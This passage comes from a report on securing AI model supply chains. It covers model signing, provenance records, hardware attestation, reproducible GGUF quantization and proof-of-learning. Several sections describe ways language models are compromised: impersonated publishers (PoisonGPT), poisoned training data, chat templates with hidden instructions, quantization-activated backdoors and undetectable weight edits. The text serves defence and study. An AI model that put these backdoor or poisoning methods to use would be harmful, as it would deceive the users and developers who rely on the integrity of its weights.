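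The user's software can confirm that a log entry exists, but it can't determine whether the laboratory meant to make it. Only the laboratory knows which models it intended to sign. The program's manual therefore tells publishers to watch the log for their own identity, and the Sigstore project is developing a monitor to automate the task. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this monitoring as the safeguard against rogue insiders. If a publisher never monitors the log, a thief's signature can go unnoticed, and users will keep accepting it.

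### The cost of hashing large models

Signing takes a fraction of a second, but hashing means reading every byte of the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues sped this up by splitting large files into chunks of one gigabyte, hashing many chunks at once and then hashing the list of results:

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the digests end to end. A 54-gigabyte file gives 54 digests of 32 bytes each, and the last step hashes only those 1,728 bytes.

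The tests ran on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Hashing and signing Google's 48-gigabyte gemma-7b took 2.2 seconds. Mixtral-8x22B, at 262 gigabytes, is about five and a half times as large but took 158 seconds, roughly 70 times as long, because it didn't fit in the server's memory and the program had to wait for the disk. The largest repository tested, Llama-3.1-405B at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. Signing added about half a second to the hashing each time, mostly for contacting the log. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds.

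The added time is small for a publisher. Saving a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes on the same server, and hashing it added 13 minutes. The added time matters more to a company that starts copies of a large model many times a day and wants to check the files each time.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses that case by moving the check to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models. The usual check reads the files on disk, so an attacker with access to the server could alter them between the check and loading. Some servers also send weights straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor that would normally hash them. Sentry hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes (about a million blocks for GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model), hashes thousands of blocks at the same time and combines the digests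 in a Merkle tree.

Hashing GPT2-XL on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor across the models and hash functions tested. It needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, and signing took about 9 milliseconds. A simpler method that first copied all the weights into one place needed memory for a second full copy of the model.

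The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, a hash function that runs slowly on ordinary processors. With SHA-256, which those processors have special instructions for, the largest gain on the same GPU was about 30 times. Gan and Ghodsi also compared Sentry with a basic version of Sigstore's hashing, not the chunked method. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14-gigabyte model in under a second on their server, so Sentry's advantage over a large machine that hashes in parallel may be much smaller.

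The largest model in the Sentry tests was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Many current open models are at least ten times as large. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's chips, and its model check covers only the weights. A rewritten chat template would pass that check, so users would still need an ordinary check of the other files.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone able to sign under a given identity approved a set of files, and that the user has those same files. With Sigstore, it also shows roughly when they signed. CoSAI calls this an integrity claim. Publishers can sign other claims in the same way, for example about how they trained a model, but a basic OMS signature covers only the files.

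Checking a signature is useful only if the user already knows which identity to expect. The person behind the "EleuterAI" account could have signed PoisonGPT with an ordinary Google login, and the signature would have been valid. A check against EleutherAI's real identity would have failed, but a user fooled by the account name might have copied the expected identity from the same fake page. IBM publishes its signing identity on its own website, which an intruder on the hub can't edit. If an unknown hobbyist signs two files with the same identity, the signatures show little more than that the same person released both.

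Someone who takes over the publisher's login can sign as the publisher. Sigstore makes a stolen key less dangerous, since each key is useful for only minutes, but it makes the login account more important. A leaked Hugging Face token would let a thief replace a model's files, but not sign them if the publisher signs through a separate company account. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could confirm publishers' identities themselves, so that signing happens automatically at upload, which would be easier for publishers. But a thief who took over a hub account might then also be able to sign as the publisher, and a compromised hub could approve signatures in any publisher's name. The log would still record those signatures, so a publisher who monitored it could find them.

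An honest publisher can also sign a bad model. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders added malicious code to an update while the company was building it, and the company then signed the update as usual. The attackers didn't need the signing key, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked keys. A laboratory that unknowingly trains on poisoned data would sign the resulting model in the same way.

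A signature also does not show that a version is current. If a laboratory fixes a dangerous fault in its chat template and signs a new release, the signature on the old release stays valid, so someone who controls a download site could keep offering the old one.

Signing protects users from a malicious hub altering a model only if they refuse any model without a signature from a known publisher. A hub could change the weights and delete the signature file, and a user who accepts unsigned models would not notice. CoSAI's statement that signing "completely" eliminates this risk is therefore too strong.

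### The case for Sigstore

In a 2025 position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for bringing Sigstore to AI models. They doubt that technical measures can prevent attacks on model hubs, because many of these attacks depend on deceiving people or on problems, such as malware, that security experts have failed to solve for decades. They propose making attacks easier to detect. Their precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates that engineers created after the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority.

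They also argue that older signing methods are too much work for publishers. Hugging Face already lets people sign commits with GPG, a long-established encryption program, but they have to manage their own keys, and very few do sign. PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, once accepted similar signatures but dropped them, partly because users could not verify many of them. Among newer systems, Sigsum has a public log but still requires users to manage keys. The Notary Project also requires key management and has no log. The researchers rejected SCITT, a framework closer in design to Sigstore, because it was not yet ready for regular use.

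Meiklejohn and colleagues address the objections that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools change too quickly to build on, and that any solution would add too much overhead. Their timings are good evidence against the objection about overhead. To deal with changing tools, they propose that hubs adopt signing first, so that it doesn't depend on any one training library.

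The point about urgency is harder to dismiss, because in most of the 2026 attacks described earlier, the attackers published from accounts they had created themselves. Signatures would have helped only users who looked for a known publisher's identity, and people searching for an "uncensored" model from a stranger have no such identity to look for. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is a better argument for signing. If the owners of the exposed accounts had signed their models under separate identities, anyone could have checked the files afterwards without relying on Hugging Face's records.

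Much of the support for this approach comes from the people who built it. Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the model-signing project, is also an author of the position paper and the introduction to OMS, and an editor of CoSAI's guidance. The three documents' shared preference for Sigstore is therefore not independent confirmation, though the timings and the description of the format don't depend on who wrote them.

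### Whether a secure hub is enough

Someone who downloads a model directly from a well-run hub already has some protection. The hub checks publishers' logins, controls who can change a file, keeps a record of changes and encrypts the download. It can also list a digest for each file. If the hub does all this reliably, a signature may seem to add work but little extra protection.

In *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, Kalu and Davis (2025) agree that signing can be redundant when a user downloads a file directly from a secure registry, their term for sites such as PyPI and Hugging Face. But they reply that files are often copied elsewhere. A company may keep its own copies of popular models so that its servers don't download them repeatedly. Other organisations run mirrors, which are duplicate sites that make downloads faster or more reliable. A military laboratory may carry a model on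 a portable drive to a network with no internet connection. In all these places, the file still has its signature but is no longer covered by the hub's login checks and records. The signature can be checked even on the isolated network, because the signature file contains everything the check needs.

Kalu and Davis relate the need for signing to the number of parties involved. When a developer hands a file directly to a user, the two can often manage without a signature. A registry adds a third party, and a mirror or company cache adds a fourth. Each added party creates another place where someone could alter the file or supply an old version. Kalu and Davis consider signing optional to important with three parties, and important with four.

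They also doubt that registries are as secure as the objection assumes. In 2013 intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the main site for sharing software in the Ruby language, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016 its staff found a fault that could have let someone replace certain uploaded files. The intrusion into Hugging Face, nine months after Kalu and Davis wrote, also supports their doubt. A user who relies on a "verified" mark on the hub's page without running the check is not protected against such an intrusion, because an intruder who controls the hub can display the same mark.

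Kalu and Davis's argument supports signing models, but not the full Sigstore system. They define signing broadly enough to include a list of digests that a publisher posts on its own secure website. A user could check a copy from a mirror against such a list without certificates or a public log. The reason to add those is the danger of stolen keys and rogue insiders, which Kalu and Davis hardly discuss. They also offer no measurements of how often mirrors or caches alter files.

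A developer's signature on an AI model is valid only for exact copies of the signed files. A mirror that passes on the files unchanged can pass on the signature too. A quantized GGUF file needs a new signature from the repackager, which does not show that the file came from the developer's model. The many people who download repackaged versions would therefore have no signature from the original developer to check.

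## Records of how a model was trained and packaged

A provenance record identifies the data, code, base model, settings and machine used to produce a set of weights, and it includes a digest of the weights. It can therefore show which model a quantized file came from, which the repackager's signature alone cannot. As Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues explain in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), a Google white paper, a bill of materials lists what is in an artifact, while provenance also covers how it was made.

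According to the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, an auditor who has the training data and code still can't be sure that they produced a given set of weights, because a second training run generally gives different weights. A record of where the weights came from therefore has to be made during training.

### One record, field by field

If the company in the earlier example fine-tunes the laboratory's model on legal contracts, its record might look like the one below. Most of the fields come from a list of training claims that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026).

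| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The digest of each new weight file |
| Base model | The laboratory's repository, the commit hash and the digests of its weight files |
| Data | "Contracts", version 3, with 40,000 documents and one digest for the whole set |
| Code | The company's training script, at a stated commit |
| Software | The digest of the container image and the versions of the main libraries |
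| Settings | Learning rate 0.00002, batches of 64, two passes through the data, random seed 17 |
| Machine | Eight NVIDIA H100 processors and their driver version |
| Run | Started at 09:10 on 20 April, finished at 21:40, with the digest of the log |

The company can put these entries into an in-toto statement, the same layout that model signatures use. Its subject lists the output files and their digests, and its predicate holds the claims about them. Because the signature covers both, nobody can attach the record to a different model. Tan and colleagues would store the settings and machine details only as hashes. That keeps them private, but a reader can check them only if the company later discloses the originals.

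The hobbyist's record for the GGUF file would list the company's weights as the base model. A user could then trace the file back to the company and from there to the laboratory, comparing digests at each step. If the hobbyist had converted last month's version by mistake, the digest in the record would match that version, and the user could see the error.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard form for a chain of records covering the training data, the weights, any quantized version, the deployed copy and each answer the model gives. Every record contains the hash of the one before. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force on 31 March 2026. It expires on 2 October and is not an adopted standard.

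Sharif's quantization record includes the digest of the conversion program and the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer could reveal that someone altered it during conversion, but they would not expose weights that an attacker had prepared beforehand to misbehave once quantized, because the converter would have rounded those weights normally.

### SLSA levels and how they fit training

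A dishonest publisher could fill in every field of a record with lies and sign it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is a framework that grades how difficult this would be for ordinary software. Google based it on an internal system, published it in 2021 and later gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation. Its levels for software builds are:

- **Level 0:** there are no requirements.
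- **Level 1:** the publisher supplies a record of the build, which may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so the developer doesn't write it.
- **Level 3:** the service also isolates each build from others and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own code.

Chaudhuri and colleagues apply the framework to AI by treating a training run as the build. The company could reach Level 1 by writing the above record itself. A higher level would require a training service that the company doesn't control and that has the graphics processors the job needs. In 2024 Google was adopting the SLSA format for its own models, and Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that the higher levels were particularly hard to reach.

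Long, expensive training runs are difficult to record accurately. A developer who finds a mistake in a program can usually rebuild it easily, but restarting a large training run may waste weeks of work. Many training libraries therefore let engineers add data or code to a job that is already running. If an engineer lowers the learning rate on day 12, a record made from the original settings will be wrong. Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommend signing the intermediate copies of the weights during long runs on shared systems. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a corrupted copy after an interruption. Their signing library leaves this off by default because the copies can be huge.

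Large runs also use many machines, and a complete record must account for every file that any of them reads. Training libraries can log the files they open, but they miss files that a program reads some other way. System logs cover all file access, though it is often hard to match an entry to a dataset. The most reliable method Chaudhuri and colleagues describe is a sandbox that blocks every file not on a declared list. An organisation would have to make all its teams use it, and training is difficult to sandbox because it runs on specialised hardware.

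If its contracts are private, the company can publish a digest of them instead, but outsiders cannot tell what the digest represents. Sharif suggests hashing each document and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, as Rekor does with log entries. The company could then prove that one document was in the training data without revealing the others. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, a proof would need about 24 digests. The company could not use the tree in a similar way to prove that a document is absent, which a developer accused of training on someone's book might need to do.

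People also make decisions during training that are hard to record. For many language models, human raters score sample answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour the answers they preferred. A digest of the ratings shows which ones the developer used, but not whether the raters were careful or honest. If someone later discovers a malicious rater or a fault in a training library, the developer can still use the records to find every model trained with that person's scores or that library.

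### How a protected processor attests to a job

With SLSA, users have to trust whoever runs the build service. Hardware attestation shifts much of that trust to the maker of a chip. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the processor isolates, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what is inside. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system for language models with Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. It works as follows:

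1. The Intel processor hashes the software of a protected virtual machine as it creates the machine.
2. A user requests a job, such as fine-tuning, and supplies the inputs and a fresh challenge value, so that nobody can pass off an old result as new.
3. Software inside the protected machine hashes the base model, data and settings as it reads them.
4. The software runs the job, and the graphics processor supplies signed evidence that it is genuine and in its protected mode.
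5. The software hashes the new weights.
6. Intel's signing component signs a statement that covers all these hashes and the challenge.
7. Anyone checking the statement verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the ones they expect.

A company could change the software to report false hashes. But the processor has already hashed that software in step 1, so the signed statement would show an unfamiliar version. This protection works only if the person checking knows the hash of an honest version, so somebody must have inspected the code.

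Large datasets complicate step 3 because they often don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where an attacker could change a document after the software has hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each document as the training program reads it. Training programs read documents in random order, so the researchers use a hash that doesn't depend on order. It converts each document to a large number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed prime.

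This method takes about 2.4 milliseconds per document. In a test with GPT-2, a small older language model, it added 24 minutes to a 401-minute training run. When the dataset did fit in protected memory, attestation added only about three seconds. For fine-tuning three newer models with up to 8 billion weights, attestation accounted for at most 2.3% of the total time. Quantizing the 8-billion-weight model took 813 seconds with attestation and 774 without, which suggests that a repackager could attest to a conversion without adding much time.

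These figures exclude the overhead of the protected machine itself, because they compare the system with the same job running in a protected machine without attestation. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) cites an earlier study in which Chrapek and colleagues reported that overhead as under 10% for models such as Llama 2.

Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, such as a device attached to the memory connections. This exclusion matters when a publisher trains a model on its own servers, because the publisher then has both a reason to lie and physical access to the machines. Renting a protected machine from a cloud company reduces the risk, unless the publisher and the cloud company collude.

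### Atlas, Laminator, AICert and AIBoMGen

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from some of the same researchers, makes a separate signed statement for each property of a model, such as its training run, the make-up of its training data or its score on a test. For the score, it runs the test inside the protected environment and signs the result together with the digests of the model and the test data, so a publisher could not change a 70% score to 90% without invalidating the signature. The largest model tested had only 14.7 million weights. Training it took almost 11 hours on an ordinary processor, and attestation added 1.4 seconds.

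Atlas is designed to cover a model's whole history, from data preparation to deployment. At each stage, it hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record that contains the hash of the previous record. It stores the records in a public log based on Rekor. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two small language models. Their version protected only the work on the main processor, which is a serious gap because most of the training of large models runs on graphics processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that Atlas hashes whole files, so someone could change the data between hashing and use.

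Mithril Security built AICert after its PoisonGPT demonstration. AICert uses a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that keeps hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert adds hashes of the training inputs and finished weights, and that the cloud provider supplies a signed copy of all the hashes. Millet's *AICert v1.0* describes it as a proof of concept that handles only fine-tuning. Users must trust both the cloud provider and AICert's own code.

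In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) designed a neutral training service of the same name that observes each job and signs the record. The service needs no protected hardware. The researchers object that protected processors are costly, tie users to particular suppliers and have a history of security flaws. But users of AIBoMGen have to trust the service's operator, and anyone who stole its one signing key could forge records for any model. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

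To keep users from interfering with the record, AIBoMGen accepts their data, models and settings but not their code. It supports only simple classification and prediction tasks in one training library, TensorFlow, so a laboratory developing a new kind of language model could not use it.

| System | Described by | What it attests | What users must trust | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Spoczynski and colleagues | Inputs, outputs and software at each stage, linked in a chain | Intel's hardware and the operator of the log | Under 8% of training time in preliminary tests |
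| Laminator | Duddu and colleagues | Training, data make-up, test scores and individual answers | Intel's hardware and whoever certifies the datasets and measuring software | At most 0.32% for training |
| AICert | Mithril Security | Inputs, software and resulting weights of a fine-tuning job | The cloud provider and AICert's code | None reported |
| AIBoMGen | Vandendriessche and colleagues | Data, base model, settings, software and results of a training job | The training service and its signing key | About 0.4 seconds per job |

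The overheads are not directly comparable. AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, but those were tiny jobs, and hashing a 54-gigabyte model would take longer. Laminator's highest percentage overhead comes from an 11-second job, to which it added 35 milliseconds. The tests indicate that making a record takes little time compared with training, but none of them involved a large language model trained from scratch on many machines.

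### A gate that checks the records

Attestations protect users only if someone checks them before using a model. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic checkpoint, called a promotion gate, that examines each model, dataset or software package from outside an organisation before anyone there can train with it or deploy it.

The publisher supplies the training record and a second set of claims about the release, such as its file format, whether it includes custom code, its scan results and the permissions it needs. The gate rejects unsafe formats, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files. It then allows the artifact, blocks it or quarantines it for human review, and stores the reasons. An organisation can also connect tools that load a suspicious model in isolation and watch for unexpected behaviour, such as trying to connect to the internet.

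In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signer identity and is stored in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial load then shows the model starting strange programs, the gate blocks it. Such a gate would probably have stopped the fake Qwen2 repositories of autumn 2026, which depended on custom code from unknown accounts.

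The gate also limits the permissions and internet access of the models it admits. Those limits might not have stopped the fake Llama model from November, which was built to send stolen passwords to Hugging Face itself.

Tan and colleagues have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no results. They intend to try the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the figures they plan to collect on false alarms, delays and how often staff make exceptions will be more informative.

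Google already runs a similar gate for its own software, called Binary Authorization for Borg, which SLSA is based on. It is designed to let a program run in Google's data centres only if several people have approved the code and an approved service has built it. Google can require this because it controls both the build service and the data centres. A company that downloads models from strangers can't make them supply records, and a strict gate would block many harmless models whose publishers never made records.

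### What a truthful record can miss

A record can accurately describe a training run on poisoned data. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that AIBoMGen can reject badly formed data but not harmful data in the correct format. Sharif cites 2025 research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the models tested. In a collection of 15 million documents, that is about one in 60,000. The collection's digest would still be correct, as would a proof that any one of the 250 was in it.

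Signing a claim also doesn't verify it. Sharif's sample record includes claims that all the data is licensed and that a screening for poisoned data flagged no documents, and readers have to take the publisher's word for both. Even a hardware attestation shows only that a particular program ran. Duddu and colleagues note that it can confirm that a developer used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the method's code was correct.

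A publisher can also choose where the record begins. Suppose the company first fine-tunes the laboratory's model on a secret dataset, then runs a second, attested job on the legal contracts and lists the intermediate model as its base. Every entry in the record is true, but the secret dataset does not appear. A user would catch this by checking that the base model's digest matches the laboratory's release, but not by checking only that the record is complete and correctly signed. Neither check would reveal what the laboratory left out about its own training.

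## Rebuilding a model to check that it matches its stated inputs

Anyone who doubts a record of how a file was made can check it by repeating the work. If the result matches the published file byte for byte, the stated inputs produce that file. Programmers already check ordinary software this way. The same check can work for quantized models, although publishers rarely record enough to make it straightforward. Training is much harder to repeat, so researchers have looked for ways to re-run only parts of it or to make a full second run match the first.

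### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

The developers of an open-source program publish its source code, but most people download the finished program. Reading the source doesn't protect them if an intruder adds code during the build, as happened at SolarWinds. A reproducible build produces the same bytes whenever someone repeats it from the same recorded inputs. An outsider can therefore build the program from source and compare its digest with that of the published version.

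Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of software packages, tests its packages by building each one twice under deliberately different conditions. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that about 96.9% of the packages in one recent version came out identical. Reaching that level took about a decade of engineering. Many of the differences between builds were trivial, such as the time of the build or the name of the folder it ran in, and developers could remove them. Debian also records the build environment, including tool versions, so others can recreate it.

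### Why the same model can come out with different numbers

Computers round the result of almost every calculation with fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can change their total. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 at 32 bits and then rounding the total to 16 bits. The true total, about 23.3828132, is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit values, so adding 0.2 last gives 23.390625, while adding it before 13.162813186645508 gives 23.375.

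A graphics processor splits a large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of processor split it differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences grow during training, which involves an enormous number of such sums, because each step starts from the results of the one before. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software version and random seed. Each type produced different weights, although repeated runs on the same type matched exactly.

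The compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, can also change the result. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. Some compilers combine the two steps this way by default, which is called floating-point contraction. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.25 × 1.25 − 1.56. Rounding the product (1.5625) to 1.56 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0025.

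Developers can't remove these differences the way they remove a timestamp, because they end up in the weights themselves.

### What determines a quantized file

Liu and Tsai describe quantization with a formula:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the finished GGUF file and T is the conversion that makes it. The conversion depends on five things:

- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ (theta) is the recipe, which sets how many bits to use for each part of the model.
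- C is the calibration data, usually an "importance matrix" that shows which weights matter most when the model processes sample text.
- M is everything else in the file, including the tokenizer and chat template.
- E is the environment, meaning the version of the conversion program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

The environment matters because tiny rounding differences can change the converted weights. The most popular GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks and store each weight as a small whole number, along with a scale for the block. With a scale of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.31 becomes 3, which the software later reads back as 0.3. The converter tries many scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can determine which one it keeps, and a different scale can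 change the numbers stored for the whole block.

Liu and Tsai tested whether llama.cpp, the main program for making and running GGUF files, produces identical files on different machines. They converted one model into four formats on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. With the default settings, three of the four formats differed between the machines. When they turned off floating-point contraction, all four matched. Turning it off had no measurable effect on quality in the one model and format they tested. A developer had proposed turning it off by default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the proposal as of September 2026.

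### A census of 198 repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which contained no GGUF weights. They found that no publisher of the other 198 had disclosed everything needed to repeat the conversion. Publishers gave the llama.cpp version on 19 model cards, but none fully described the build environment, including the compiler, its settings and the processor.

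This result is partly due to the file format, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Publishers could have described the environment on the model card instead, but the researchers searched all 198 cards and found no such details.

The full-precision weights and any calibration data were easier to find, and were available for 148 of the 198 repositories. This is a generous count because it includes cases where only the parent model's weights were available, even though the GGUF file came from a fine-tuned version. The number fell to 111 when the repository itself had to include a full-precision file.

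A file may be reproducible even if the record is missing. A verifier can guess the settings, run the conversion and compare the result with the original file. If the two match exactly, the guess was right and the missing record no longer matters. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it could come from tampering or from a wrong guess about the compiler. The zero in the census therefore measures what publishers disclose, not how many of the files a determined person could rebuild.

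### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, bartowski, to find out what was missing in practice. They tried one 4-bit file (in the Q4_K_M format) and one 8-bit file (Q8_0) from each repository. Bartowski discloses more than most publishers, including the llama.cpp version, the full-precision file and the importance matrix.

The table shows how many tensors (blocks of numbers) matched exactly when the researchers rebuilt the files on an x86 computer. They first used llama.cpp's standard recipe with only what was on the model card and in the repository, then the publisher's actual recipe.

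| Model | 4-bit, standard recipe | 4-bit, actual recipe | 8-bit, standard recipe | 8-bit, actual recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 339 of 339 | 339 of 339 |

Only one file matched completely at first. The label "Q4_K_M" did not fully describe the three newer models, because the publisher had stored some of their tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. The header of each finished file shows these choices, so the researchers could copy them.

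The other missing setting was floating-point contraction. The x86 version of llama.cpp had it off by default, so the correct recipe was enough to rebuild seven of the eight files there. On the ARM computer, five of the eight matched after the researchers also turned contraction off. Two of the remaining files differed in a single tensor, where the two processors wrote blocks of zeros differently, so the digests would not match even though the models would behave identically.

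The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B never matched on either computer, even after six attempts with different settings. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the exact processor it is built on. Build records are therefore most useful for older files, which are the hardest to rebuild by guesswork.

The importance matrix caused a separate problem. For one model, Liu and Tsai had the same sample text and software version, but none of the 186 sets of values they calculated matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%. Quantizing the model with their own matrix changed 141 of its 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to rebuild a file therefore has to share the matrix itself, not just the text used to make it.

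All eight files came from one publisher, and the researchers later had similar success with two files of an IBM Granite model from the same publisher. The trial shows that some recent files can be rebuilt exactly, but it doesn't show what share of the 198 repositories would pass.

### Linking the quantized file to the original

In the earlier example, the hobbyist could add a backdoor while converting the company's legal model to GGUF, and both the company's signature on the model and the hobbyist's signature on the GGUF file could still be valid, because neither signature is evidence of how the conversion was done. To check that the GGUF file is a faithful conversion, someone has to convert the company's weights again and get the same result.

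Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs, so that others can do this. It would need to include:

- the digest of the full-precision weights
- the precision of every tensor, and not just a label such as "Q4_K_M"
- the digest of the exact importance matrix
- the tokenizer, chat template and other contents of the file
- the llama.cpp version, processor type and compiler settings, including whether contraction was on

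Independent volunteers or companies could then rebuild the file and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users would only have to look them up. The tool ggufpacker already stores these inputs for the files it makes. Existing standards require less. For example, the program digest in Sharif's quantization record isn't enough for someone with another type of computer to build an equivalent copy.

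Accepting a file that nearly matches would leave room for an attacker, though it would be simpler. Changing only the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights. Liu and Tsai found that this kind of change usually moves each weight much less than tampering does, and they designed statistical tests to tell the two apart. But an attacker could still hide about two million small edits in that model if the verifier didn't know the original environment.

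Researchers made a few edits to the numbers for a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edits were too small for any of their tests to detect, but an exact comparison would have revealed them.

### Attacks that an exact rebuild cannot catch

A rebuild shows that the stated inputs produce the file, but the inputs can be harmful. In a quantization-activated attack, a model behaves normally at full precision and turns harmful only after someone quantizes it. Quantization rounds many different weights to the same stored value. With steps of 0.1, for instance, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore choose weights that pass tests at full precision but round to a harmful model.

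*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by Egashira and colleagues, demonstrated such an attack on GGUF. The attack works even if the person who converts the model is honest, and an independent rebuild would reproduce the harmful file exactly. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but they describe this as a preliminary attempt. Testing the quantized file as well as the original gives users some protection, but a tester might still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

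The same limit applies to the other inputs. A hobbyist could choose an importance matrix that makes the model worse in some targeted way, or include a chat template with hidden instructions like those Mir2k used. If the manifest lists that input, the rebuilt file will have the same problem. A rebuild also can't reveal that the original developer trained on poisoned data.

### How many pieces a spot check needs

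A verifier who wants to save time could rebuild only a random sample of a file. Suppose the file has 10,000 units and an attacker has altered 100 of them. Each random draw has a 99% chance of missing the altered units. If the verifier can draw the same unit more than once, the chance that all n draws miss is 0.99ⁿ. This falls just below 5% after 299 draws, so the verifier then has just over a 95% chance of finding the change.

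The number of draws grows quickly as the attacker alters fewer units. The last column shows the number if the verifier never checks the same unit twice.

| Altered units out of 10,000 | Draws for a 95% chance, repeats allowed | Draws for a 95% chance, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 299 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 29,956 | 9,500 |

To find a single altered block, the verifier has to check almost the whole file. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker changed 100 blocks, checking about 810,000, or 3% of the file, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the verifier would probably still have to download all 14 gigabytes of the original weights to confirm that they are genuine. Rebuilding the whole file makes more sense, since quantizing a model of this size takes minutes.

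Spot checks are more attractive for training, where repeating everything could cost as much as the original run.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for developers to show that they trained a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) at regular intervals and logs the settings and which data each step used. The log also contains signatures of the data, so the developer can't substitute other data later.

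The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Jia and colleagues suggest checking only the intervals where the weights change most, because a forger would probably need some unusually large jumps to reach the final weights. In their tests, one pass through the data took 390 steps. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, checking one interval per pass would mean repeating a tenth of the training.

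Comparing a rebuilt model with the original has to allow for hardware differences. When researchers repeated the entire training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from the same starting point and with the data in the same order, the new weights differed from the originals almost as much as those of two independently trained models differ from each other. Repeating one training step at a time gave almost no difference. The verifier therefore has to check short intervals of training and accept any result within a set tolerance.

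That tolerance became the main weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) pointed out that passing the check shows only that a checkpoint is plausible, since many different checkpoints could fall within the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described ways to forge a log with less work than honest training.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could reproduce some of those results only under favourable settings, but then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked more widely. These attacks exploited the tolerance and the predictable choice of intervals to check. The researchers, who included several of the method's inventors, suggested a stricter comparison that stopped all the attacks known at the time, but concluded that nobody could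 prove the method secure without a better theory of how training works.

### Proof-of-training-data

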